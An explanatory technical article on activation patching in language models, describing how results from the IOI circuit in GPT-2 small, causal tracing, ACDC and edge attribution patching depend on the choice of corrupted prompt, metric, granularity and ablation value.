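# How activation patching results depend on counterfactual inputs, metrics, granularity and task data

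## Activation patching and the choices it leaves open

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves the activations of one part, which are the values it computes. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, replaces that part's activations with the saved ones, and measures how the output changes. A large change is evidence that the part carries information the behaviour depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

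Activation patching requires the researcher to choose which two inputs to use, how large a part of the model to overwrite, and how to measure the change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on such choices and worried that published findings might depend on them.

### The parts of a transformer

These networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream, and each token position has its own stream. Each layer reads the streams and adds to them.

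Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers, add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones (its attention pattern). It then adds to the stream a transformed version of the information at those positions, in proportion to the weights. The query vector at the receiving position and the key vectors at the source positions determine the weights, and the value vectors determine what the head copies. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks of artificial neurons) work on each position separately.

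After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each of the results by their sum, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the difference between their log probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits. This is one reason researchers like to measure behaviour by a logit difference.

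Most of the evidence on patching choices comes from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers refer to a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Because every component adds to the same running sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all the components before it. An experimenter can therefore change what one head contributes to a particular later component without changing what it contributes to the others. Each such connection is called an edge, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

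### Three runs on one sentence

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as a competent speaker would. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that differs in one word: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John". The measure of behaviour is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

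Patching then takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the clean prompt and saves the activations of every component of interest.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter feeds in the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes as usual.

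To compare components, researchers usually put the result on a common scale. Writing LD for the logit difference in each run, the normalised patching effect is

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

An effect of 0 means the patch left the corrupted behaviour unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 after a patch to some head. The patch closes 1.5 of the 6-point gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so its effect is 0.25. Values usually fall between 0 and 1 but can fall outside that range. For example, a component that works against the right answer gets a negative effect. The experimenter repeats the patched run for each component and averages over many prompts.

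Nanda patches the whole residual stream of GPT-2 small at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching has an effect only at the third name in the sentence (the second "John" of the clean prompt), which is the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token, from which the model makes its prediction, without passing through any other position. This shows where the information about who is giving the bag is located, but not what the model does with it. The method also cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

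This version of the procedure, called denoising, puts clean activations into a corrupted run. The reverse, noising, puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find which patches disrupt the model's behavior.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Researchers usually want to go beyond ranking components and find a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and edges that carries out the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to the whole model's on a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that in much of the literature researchers claim only that their circuit is sufficient, not that it is the smallest. Most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

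The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one for IOI in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. One can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in seven classes do roughly this.

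Wang and colleagues mainly used a refinement called path patching. Ordinary patching of a head changes the input of everything after it, so a large effect may be direct or may pass through other heads. Path patching replaces the head's output only along the path to a chosen receiver. They started with the logits as the receiver, found the heads that feed them directly, then made those heads the new receivers and continued backwards through the model. The replacement activations came from sentences built on the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and none stands out as the indirect object.

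The circuit's computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred and at which position. Induction heads produce much the same signal less directly, by attending to the token just after the first "John", where previous token heads have stored a record of the name before it. This is an unusual use of induction heads, which elsewhere continue repeated text. These heads mainly pass on a position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs that pointed to the wrong position, they got at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the next heads in the chain directly. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

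The next heads in the chain are four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for subject). At the final token, they attend to the second "John", read the signal there, and change the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a single name and looked at the logits each head would write. The name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but lower their logits. It is unclear why a model would learn to work against its own answer, but Wang and colleagues guess that doing so avoids a high loss when the answer is wrong.

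Wang and colleagues found the seventh class of heads by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. This complicates any method that judges a component by the effect of removing it.

The account leaves out the MLP layers, though the model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first. Wang and colleagues also list checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run. Keeping only the circuit and replacing the rest with average values preserved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

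Ordinary activation patching would not have found the whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched every head of GPT-2 small one at a time over 500 IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts of the kind shown above and measuring the logit difference. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. This method detected seven of the 13 heads in the five main classes: one of three name movers, three of four S-inhibition heads, both negative name movers, one of two induction heads and neither duplicate token head. Every head it detected belongs to the published circuit, but it missed some of the most important ones. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit required both path patching and considerable manual inspection.

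### Automatic search

Inspecting models by hand does not scale, so several groups have automated the search for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide circuit research into three steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour, with a dataset and a metric; decides how finely to divide the model; and patches repeatedly to remove unnecessary parts. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output towards the input. At each component, it replaces the activation of each incoming edge in turn with its value on a corrupted prompt, and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and that of the intact model. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ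 more. If the increase is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge, so a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified.

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, avoids this by calculus. It treats the output as a linear function of each activation, so that the effect of a patch is approximately the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes there. One backward pass through the network yields every gradient at once. By his estimate, patching each head at each position of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt becomes about 30,000 times cheaper. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023),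 in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u→v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v),

where the loss can simply be the metric with its sign reversed. EAP scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, averages over pairs, and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

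The approximation can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. One cause of error is that EAP uses the gradient at a single point. If the metric is flat there but changes further along, EAP gives the edge a score near zero, and with KL divergence as the metric, every gradient at the clean input is exactly zero. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which uses a method called integrated gradients to average the gradients computed at several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Five blends were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as the EAP circuits did.

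Such gradient methods are now standard. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested ways of locating circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark whose models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Gradient methods did best, along with methods that learn by optimisation which components to switch off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports further gains from combining several methods and from discarding components whose contribution was unstable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) calls attribution patching a standard part of circuit discovery and lists known ways it fails.

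None of this automates the first two of Conmy's steps. A person still chooses the dataset, the metric and how to divide the model, and these choices define the circuit that the algorithm searches for.

### What the experimenter has to decide

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six decisions involved in testing a circuit by overwriting part of a model.

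The first choice is granularity: whether the graph's units are whole layers, attention heads and MLP layers, individual neurons, or something finer. The second is the type of component to overwrite. Overwriting a node changes the input to everything downstream, overwriting an edge changes the input to one receiver, and overwriting a branch changes one complete path from input to output. Few people overwrite branches because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The third choice is the value to write in, which may be zero, an average over some set of prompts, random noise, or the component's activation on another prompt. The fourth is whether to intervene at all token positions or only some.

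The last two decisions, the direction of the patch and the set of components to patch, work together. The patch can either destroy the clean signal or restore it, and it can target either the proposed circuit or its complement, which is everything outside the circuit. To test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, the experimenter overwrites the complement during a clean run, and a good circuit should keep the behaviour going. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the experimenter overwrites the circuit itself, and the behaviour should collapse.

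The options that Miller and colleagues give as examples can be combined in 384 ways. Some combinations make no sense (writing in zeros cannot restore a clean signal, for example), but many remain, and researchers have not settled on one. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven well-known studies, from work on gender bias in 2020 to a 2023 study of how a model recalls facts about athletes, and found that no two used the same methodology.

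| Subject of the study | Granularity | Component | Value written in | Token positions | Direction | Set patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean prompt | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Path to discover, node to evaluate | Mean | Specific | Destroy | Complement |
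| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted prompt | All | Destroy | Complement |
| Python docstrings | Heads | Node | Clean prompt | Specific to discover, all to evaluate | Restore | Circuit |
| Greater-Than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | All | Destroy | Complement |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Destroy | Complement |

The Greater-Than and sports studies differ only in how they treat token positions, and Greater-Than and ACDC differ only in their use of paths and edges. The gender bias and IOI studies have almost nothing in common except that both look at attention heads. The IOI row lists two methods because the study used one to find its circuit and another to test it.

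The metric is one of two more decisions that lie outside the six. The logit difference compares two tokens, the probability of the right answer compares that answer with the whole vocabulary, and KL divergence measures any change in the output. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference for their benchmark but add that no choice is perfect, because the metric helps define the task.

The other is the dataset, meaning both the clean prompts and their corrupted counterparts. A single pair of prompts can mislead. For example, Nanda points out that GPT-2 small prefers "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the typical logit difference of 3 on this task, and that this bias cancels only if the experimenter also runs the prompts with the names' roles swapped. Using more prompts removes that kind of noise, but the results still depend on the kind of prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda write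 that a patching result doesn't show how the model behaves outside the distribution of prompts used to produce it.

These choices can change a circuit's score even when the circuit stays the same. The published IOI circuit scored 87% in its original test, but when Miller and colleagues tested it again under other combinations of choices, some scores were above 100% and some were below zero.

Zhang and Nanda treat the variation largely as a problem of technique, because some settings push the model into states it never enters in normal use or hide components that matter. They think researchers should avoid those settings. Miller and colleagues think better technique can't remove a good part of the variation, because the ablation "partly determines the task". In their view, two experimenters with different settings may both be right because they are answering different questions. The two views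 are partly compatible, since some settings can be plainly bad while several good ones still give different results. But they call for different responses when results conflict, and on the second view a phrase like "the IOI circuit" is incomplete unless it specifies how the circuit was measured.

How much this matters in larger models is hard to judge from GPT-2 small. It scores 92% on IOI in the MIB benchmark but no more than 10% on any of the benchmark's other tasks, and Mueller and colleagues warn that it may rely on different mechanisms from those of larger models. In the models that researchers have examined closely, though, they can change one choice at a time and see which findings still hold.

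## Choosing the corrupted prompt

If a component has the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs, patching it changes nothing, no matter how much the model depends on it. Activation patching can therefore detect only components whose activations differ between the two runs, and the choice of corrupted prompt determines which components those are.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with Merkel or Biden. It misses components that recognise a statement about political leadership, or that make the model answer with a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts. The model may still need those components to answer "Germany".

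This limitation also makes the method precise. A model processes many properties of a sentence at once, and a good contrast holds most of them fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several contrasts for studying how a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country locates the components that determine which fact to recall. Overwriting a component with zeros can't isolate one property in this way, because the output can change if the component carried any of this information.

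Patching a component has a measurable effect only if its activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, later components use that difference, and the metric captures the result.

### A model with two signals

A made-up example shows how much the ranking of components can depend on the contrast. Suppose a model solves the IOI task with two signals about the repeated name. The position signal p indicates where in the sentence that name first occurred, and the identity signal t indicates which name it is. Each signal is +1 when it favours "Mary" and −1 when it favours "John". A separate head carries each signal, and the logit difference is

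LD = 2p + t.

On the clean prompt both signals are +1, so the logit difference is 3. The experimenter then restores one head at a time in a corrupted run:

| Signal that the corrupted prompt flips | Corrupted LD | LD with position head restored | Effect of position head | LD with identity head restored | Effect of identity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
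| Both | −3 | 1 | 0.67 | −1 | 0.33 |

If the corrupted prompt flips only position, the corrupted logit difference is −2 + 1 = −1. Restoring the position head brings the difference back to 3, which closes the whole gap. Restoring the identity head does nothing, because its output was already correct. If the prompt flips only identity, restoring the identity head closes the whole gap and restoring the position head does nothing. If the prompt flips both signals, the gap is 6 points, of which the position head closes 4 and the identity head closes 2.

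An experimenter who used only the first contrast would report that the position head does the task, while one who used only the second would report that the identity head does it. Normalisation hides part of this disagreement, because the identity head gets a perfect score under the second contrast even though restoring it moves the logit difference by only 2 points, half as much as restoring the position head does under the first. The sizes of normalised effects from different contrasts can therefore be compared only if the experimenter also reports the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

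The toy model simplifies an effect that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. The four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, carry both a position signal and an identity signal. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues built sets of sentences that preserved or inverted the position signal and preserved, inverted or scrambled the identity signal, then patched the heads' outputs from these sentences into the original ones. The logit difference was 3.55 without patching. It fell to 2.45 with patches from sentences that had unrelated names in the same positions, to −0.99 with patches from sentences in which the first two names were swapped, and to −3.16 with patches that inverted both signals. The measured effect of the same four heads is therefore 1.1, 4.5 or 6.7 logits, depending on the source of the patch.

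In these results, the logit difference is about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the identity signal, where each signal is +1 when preserved and −1 when inverted, and the identity signal is 0 when scrambled. The mean error of this fit is 7% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the position signal encodes by lengthening the text before the names while keeping the distance between the two mentions of the subject constant. Patching in the S-inhibition outputs from these sentences left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57, compared with 3.56 before). Because the experimenters knew exactly what they had changed, this null result suggests that the signal depends on the distance between the two mentions, not on their absolute position in the prompt.

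Flipping only one signal makes the normalised score harder to use with real sentences. Swapping only the first two names gives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is still "Mary". The original and swapped prompts then have about the same logit difference, so the denominator of the normalised effect is close to zero. Wang and colleagues avoided this by patching into the original sentences and reporting the raw logit difference.

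### Contrasts for the indirect object task

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", along with the property each one traces. The examples show only the names from each prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one or more names but keep the pattern | Alice and Bob, Alice (or with only one of the two names replaced) | The parts of the model that represent the names themselves |
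| Make the other person the giver | John and Mary, Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| Swap the two names throughout | Mary and John, Mary | The identity of the indirect object but not its position |
| Break the pattern by changing one name | John and Mary, Alice; Alice and Mary, John | What is specific to IOI, such as the fact that a name occurs twice |
| Replace all the names | Alice and Bob, Charlie | All the relevant components |

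In the toy model's terms, making the other person the giver flips both signals, and swapping the names throughout flips only identity.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring a model, because they help narrow down what each component tracks. They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing both "Nobel" and "Peace" with random words can show which components matter. Replacing only one of them can then show which components depend on that word. Small changes also counteract the typically low sensitivity of denoising and the typically high sensitivity of noising.

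For confirming a proposed circuit, they instead recommend corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute. The experimenter puts corrupted activations into every component outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. A narrow contrast would make this test too easy, because the components outside the circuit would keep any information that both prompts share, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute their contribution to the circuit. This is why Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Activations averaged over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

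The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how to interpret a moderate effect. When the corrupted prompt makes the other person the giver, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and the logit difference might be −3 compared with 3 on the clean prompt. A patch that removes this bias without supplying any information about the right answer brings the logit difference to 0, which counts as an effect of 0.5. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, the logit difference should start near 0 because the prompt gives little evidence for either "Mary" or "John". A patch can then raise it only by increasing the logit for "Mary" relative to "John".

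### Gaussian noise instead of different words

An experimenter can also corrupt a prompt without changing any words. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on a factual prompt and saved its activations. They then reran the prompt with random Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. The standard deviation of the noise was three times that of the embeddings. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value. They measured that state's effect as the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

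Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues also measured the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately at this position. The MLP contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contribution at 1.6. From this they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

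They supported the proposal with a further test. They froze the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state, so that restoring an earlier state could no longer influence them. The lowest layers then lost their effect, which did not happen when they froze attention. They also reported that causal tracing was robust to different noise settings. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which builds on the method, repeated the procedure on 501 facts in a larger model, GPT-J, and found a similar causal structure, apart from a strong effect of the earliest attention layers at the last subject token. These checks address whether the finding holds in other models and with other noise settings, but not whether it holds when the corrupted prompt is ordinary text.

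Noise is attractive mainly because it is convenient. It turns any sentence into its own corrupted version, while replacing words requires a second sentence that matches the first token for token. But the amount of noise matters a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

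Zhang and Nanda compared noise with what they call symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. One pair is about which cities the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are in, and another is about which sports Honus Wagner and Don Shula play. Each prompt was the clean prompt in one experiment and the corrupted one in another. Zhang and Nanda then restored MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, several adjacent layers at a time.

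Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. Zhang and Nanda found no salient peak with replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together. They saw a similar disparity in GPT-2 large. An experimenter who had started with replacement might never have singled out the middle MLP layers.

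On other tasks the two methods also disagreed, but not always in the same way:

- **Arithmetic in GPT-J.** For addition and subtraction, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched.
- **Greater-Than in GPT-2 small.** Replacing the last two digits of the starting year with "01" picked out heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, which earlier work had also found. The heads that noise picked out were mostly different ones, with 7.10 and 9.1 as the main exceptions.
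- **Python docstrings in a four-layer model.** Both methods found heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the name of the next argument. With logit difference as the metric, noise also flagged several heads that replacement did not.

Zhang and Nanda repeated their search of GPT-2 small's heads on IOI, adding noise to the embedding of the second "John" instead of replacing the name with "Mary". With logit difference as the metric, noise detected the same seven heads as replacement, plus a duplicate token head, 3.0. With probability or KL divergence, noise missed an S-inhibition head (8.10) and a name mover (9.9) that replacement detected. It also gave head 0.10 a negative effect, as if the head hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda saw this attention pattern largely disappear under noise, perhaps because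 0.10 is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

### Does noise break the model?

Head 0.10 illustrates the main objection to Gaussian noise, which is that it takes the model off distribution. An embedding plus a large random vector does not correspond to any word, and the model never received such inputs in training, so its components may behave in ways they never would on text. A patching effect measured in this state could reflect the model's response to damaged input instead of the mechanism that normally produces the answer. Zhang and Nanda point out that the same concern applies to any intervention that creates unfamiliar activations, including ablation.

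They looked for signs of such damage in the name movers. On clean IOI prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Under replacement, the heads attended in the same way, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Under noise, their attention to the correct name fell to 0.26, and the other name received 0.21.

This drop is weak evidence on its own. When noise obscures the second "John", the prompt no longer shows which name occurred twice, so even undamaged name movers might divide their attention between the two names. A second result is harder to explain this way. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads in the replacement condition, the normalised logit difference recovered fully, to 1.04. Under noise, the same intervention brought it only to 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. They speculate that noise sends other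 corrupted information into the name movers, which restoring the S-inhibition heads cannot correct, but they describe their evidence as tentative.

They are also careful not to call the results from noise illusory or inflated, since a disagreement between two methods does not show which is wrong. If noise always exaggerated how concentrated a computation is, it should have given the sharper peaks in arithmetic too, but it did not.

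For factual recall, the difference could also arise because noise obscures more information about the subject than replacement does. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple leaves a famous landmark in the prompt, so activations that encode "this is a landmark" may hardly change. Noise obscures both the subject's identity and what kind of thing it is. If the middle MLP layers supply both, restoring them should help more after noise than after replacement, even if the model stays entirely on distribution. Zhang and Nanda's comparison does not separate this explanation from the off-distribution one.

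If the ordinary explanation is right, the two methods measure different things. Patching with noise shows what restores the answer when the model can barely identify the subject, while patching with replacement shows what distinguishes one subject from another of the same kind. A claim about where the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower seems closer to the second, which makes the weak peak under replacement a real problem for the original interpretation. Meng and colleagues do have evidence that doesn't rely on noise. They made GPT-2 XL produce a new fact by editing the weights of a single middle MLP layer. This shows that the layer can hold a fact, but not that the model stored the original fact there.

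Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement, with noise as a fallback for prompts that have no suitable counterpart. The off-distribution argument supports this advice. A simpler reason is that replacement lets an experimenter state exactly what differs between the two prompts.

### Which words to change

An experimenter who corrupts a prompt by replacing words must also choose which words to replace. In the IOI experiments above, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John". They also tried keeping it and replacing the first two names with unrelated ones, changing "John and Mary ... John" to something like "Alice and Bob ... John".

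After this change, patching with logit difference as the metric detected all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and both negative name movers. It detected no other heads, so it missed all four S-inhibition heads. When the second "John" was corrupted instead, patching had detected three of the S-inhibition heads but only one name mover, 9.9.

The circuit's structure helps to explain this. The corrupted prompt "John and Mary ... Mary" still contains both candidate names and changes only which one is repeated. Restoring an S-inhibition head helps to redirect all the name movers towards "Mary", while restoring a single name mover brings back only that head's share of the copying. In "Alice and Bob ... John", "Mary" does not occur, so redirecting attention cannot produce it. The patch has to supply the name itself, and the name movers carry it.

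Together, the two corruptions detect nine of the 13 heads in the circuit's five main classes. The first alone detects seven and the second five. With logit difference as the metric, changing which names were corrupted altered six detections, while switching from replacement to noise on the second "John" altered one. At least for this task, the choice of words to corrupt mattered more than the choice between replacement and noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices wherever a prompt has more than one key word. Their experiments cover only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

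### Multiple-choice questions and proteins

Two studies from 2026 compare contrasts on very different tasks. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions, which requires both finding the right answer and outputting its letter. They compared two kinds of corrupted prompt on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which are much larger than GPT-2 small.

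Suppose the clean prompt offers "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and white is correct. A corrupted prompt can change the correct answer from A to B in two ways. It can swap the letters, which gives "(B) white" and "(A) grey", or swap the texts, which gives "(A) grey" and "(B) white".

Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream at the line break after each option. Because the options no longer matched, they tried two positions for each clean activation, after the option with the same text and after the option with the same letter. The table gives the normalised effect on the logit of the clean answer, where 1 is full recovery.

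| Model | What the corrupted prompt swaps | Patch into option with same text | Patch into option with same letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Letters | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Texts | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Texts | 0.71 | 0.91 |

With letter swaps alone, matching options by text and matching them by letter look almost equally good in both models, so an experimenter could not tell which works better. With text swaps, matching by text works much better in Llama, while matching by letter has the advantage in Qwen. Wong and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the two models store summaries of the options.

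Another of their findings did not depend on the contrast. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether an option is correct, and then patched only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. Matching by letter gave effects between 0.38 and 0.87 across both models and both kinds of corruption. Matching by text gave effects between −0.28 and 0.05. This is stronger evidence that the signal along this direction is tied to the letter, at least for the single question format they used.

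In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between contrasts in protein language models. They studied models that learn to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. When the researchers hide an amino acid in one copy, the model can find the answer in the other. To build a corrupted input, they altered the copy containing the answer and left the copy with the hidden amino acid intact.

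They compared circuits in the 1.4-billion-parameter model ESM-3 under four ways of altering the copy:

- replacing every amino acid with the one most similar to it, according to a standard table of evolutionary substitutions
- replacing half of the amino acids with the least similar ones
- shuffling the segment
- covering the whole segment with mask tokens

Before looking for circuits, Pomerants and colleagues checked these changes by making the same alterations to a control segment at the same distance on the other side of the hidden amino acid. Altering the repeated copy damaged the predictions much more, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the sequence. Altering only 20% of the copy had a weaker effect, and they did not use those versions to find circuits.

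For each alteration, Pomerants and colleagues found the smallest circuit that retained 85% of the model's performance. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other alterations contained most of the same components. Circuits found with one alteration also performed comparably when tested with another. They conclude that the choice of alteration affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed.

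This result is compatible with the IOI experiments. All four protein alterations destroy the same information, the match between the two copies, so agreement is easier to expect among them than between the two IOI corruptions, one of which changes which name is repeated while the other removes the names to be copied. The protein result supports trying several ways of removing one piece of information, but it does not show that contrasts that remove different information would agree.

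Agreement was also less complete for individual neurons. Pomerants and colleagues identified neurons that respond to groups of biochemically similar amino acids. Some of these groups come from the substitution table they had used to corrupt the inputs, so the corruption might have made the search more likely to select such neurons. To check, they repeated the search with shuffled segments and recovered 83.3% of all the neurons they had found before, but only 73.5% of those that matched the substitution table or other biological concepts. Some of the loss may be sampling noise, because their selection of neurons also varied between random samples of proteins.

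## What replaces an activation, and in which direction

To remove the information in an activation, an experimenter has to write something else in its place. Researchers mainly choose among four kinds of value:

- Zero ablation writes in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation writes in the component's average activation over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation writes in the component's activation on another prompt, such as the corrupted one.
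- Optimal ablation writes in a constant that the experimenter has tuned to change the model's output as little as possible.

Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes. Mean and resample ablation, as Miller and colleagues point out, delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts but keep whatever is the same on all of them. Optimal ablation also removes only what varies, because the tuned constant can supply the part that stays the same.

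Suppose that head X adds 6 to the answer's logit on clean prompts and 4 on corrupted prompts, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Head Y adds 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones. The experimenter overwrites each head during a clean run and records how far the answer's logit falls:

| Value written in | Head X now adds | Effect of head X | Head Y now adds | Effect of head Y |
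|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Value from a corrupted prompt | 4 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Head X contributes a constant 5, plus 1 on clean prompts or minus 1 on corrupted ones. Only zero ablation removes the constant, so only it ranks X above Y. Mean ablation removes the part that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because it replaces the clean signal with the opposite signal instead of a neutral value.

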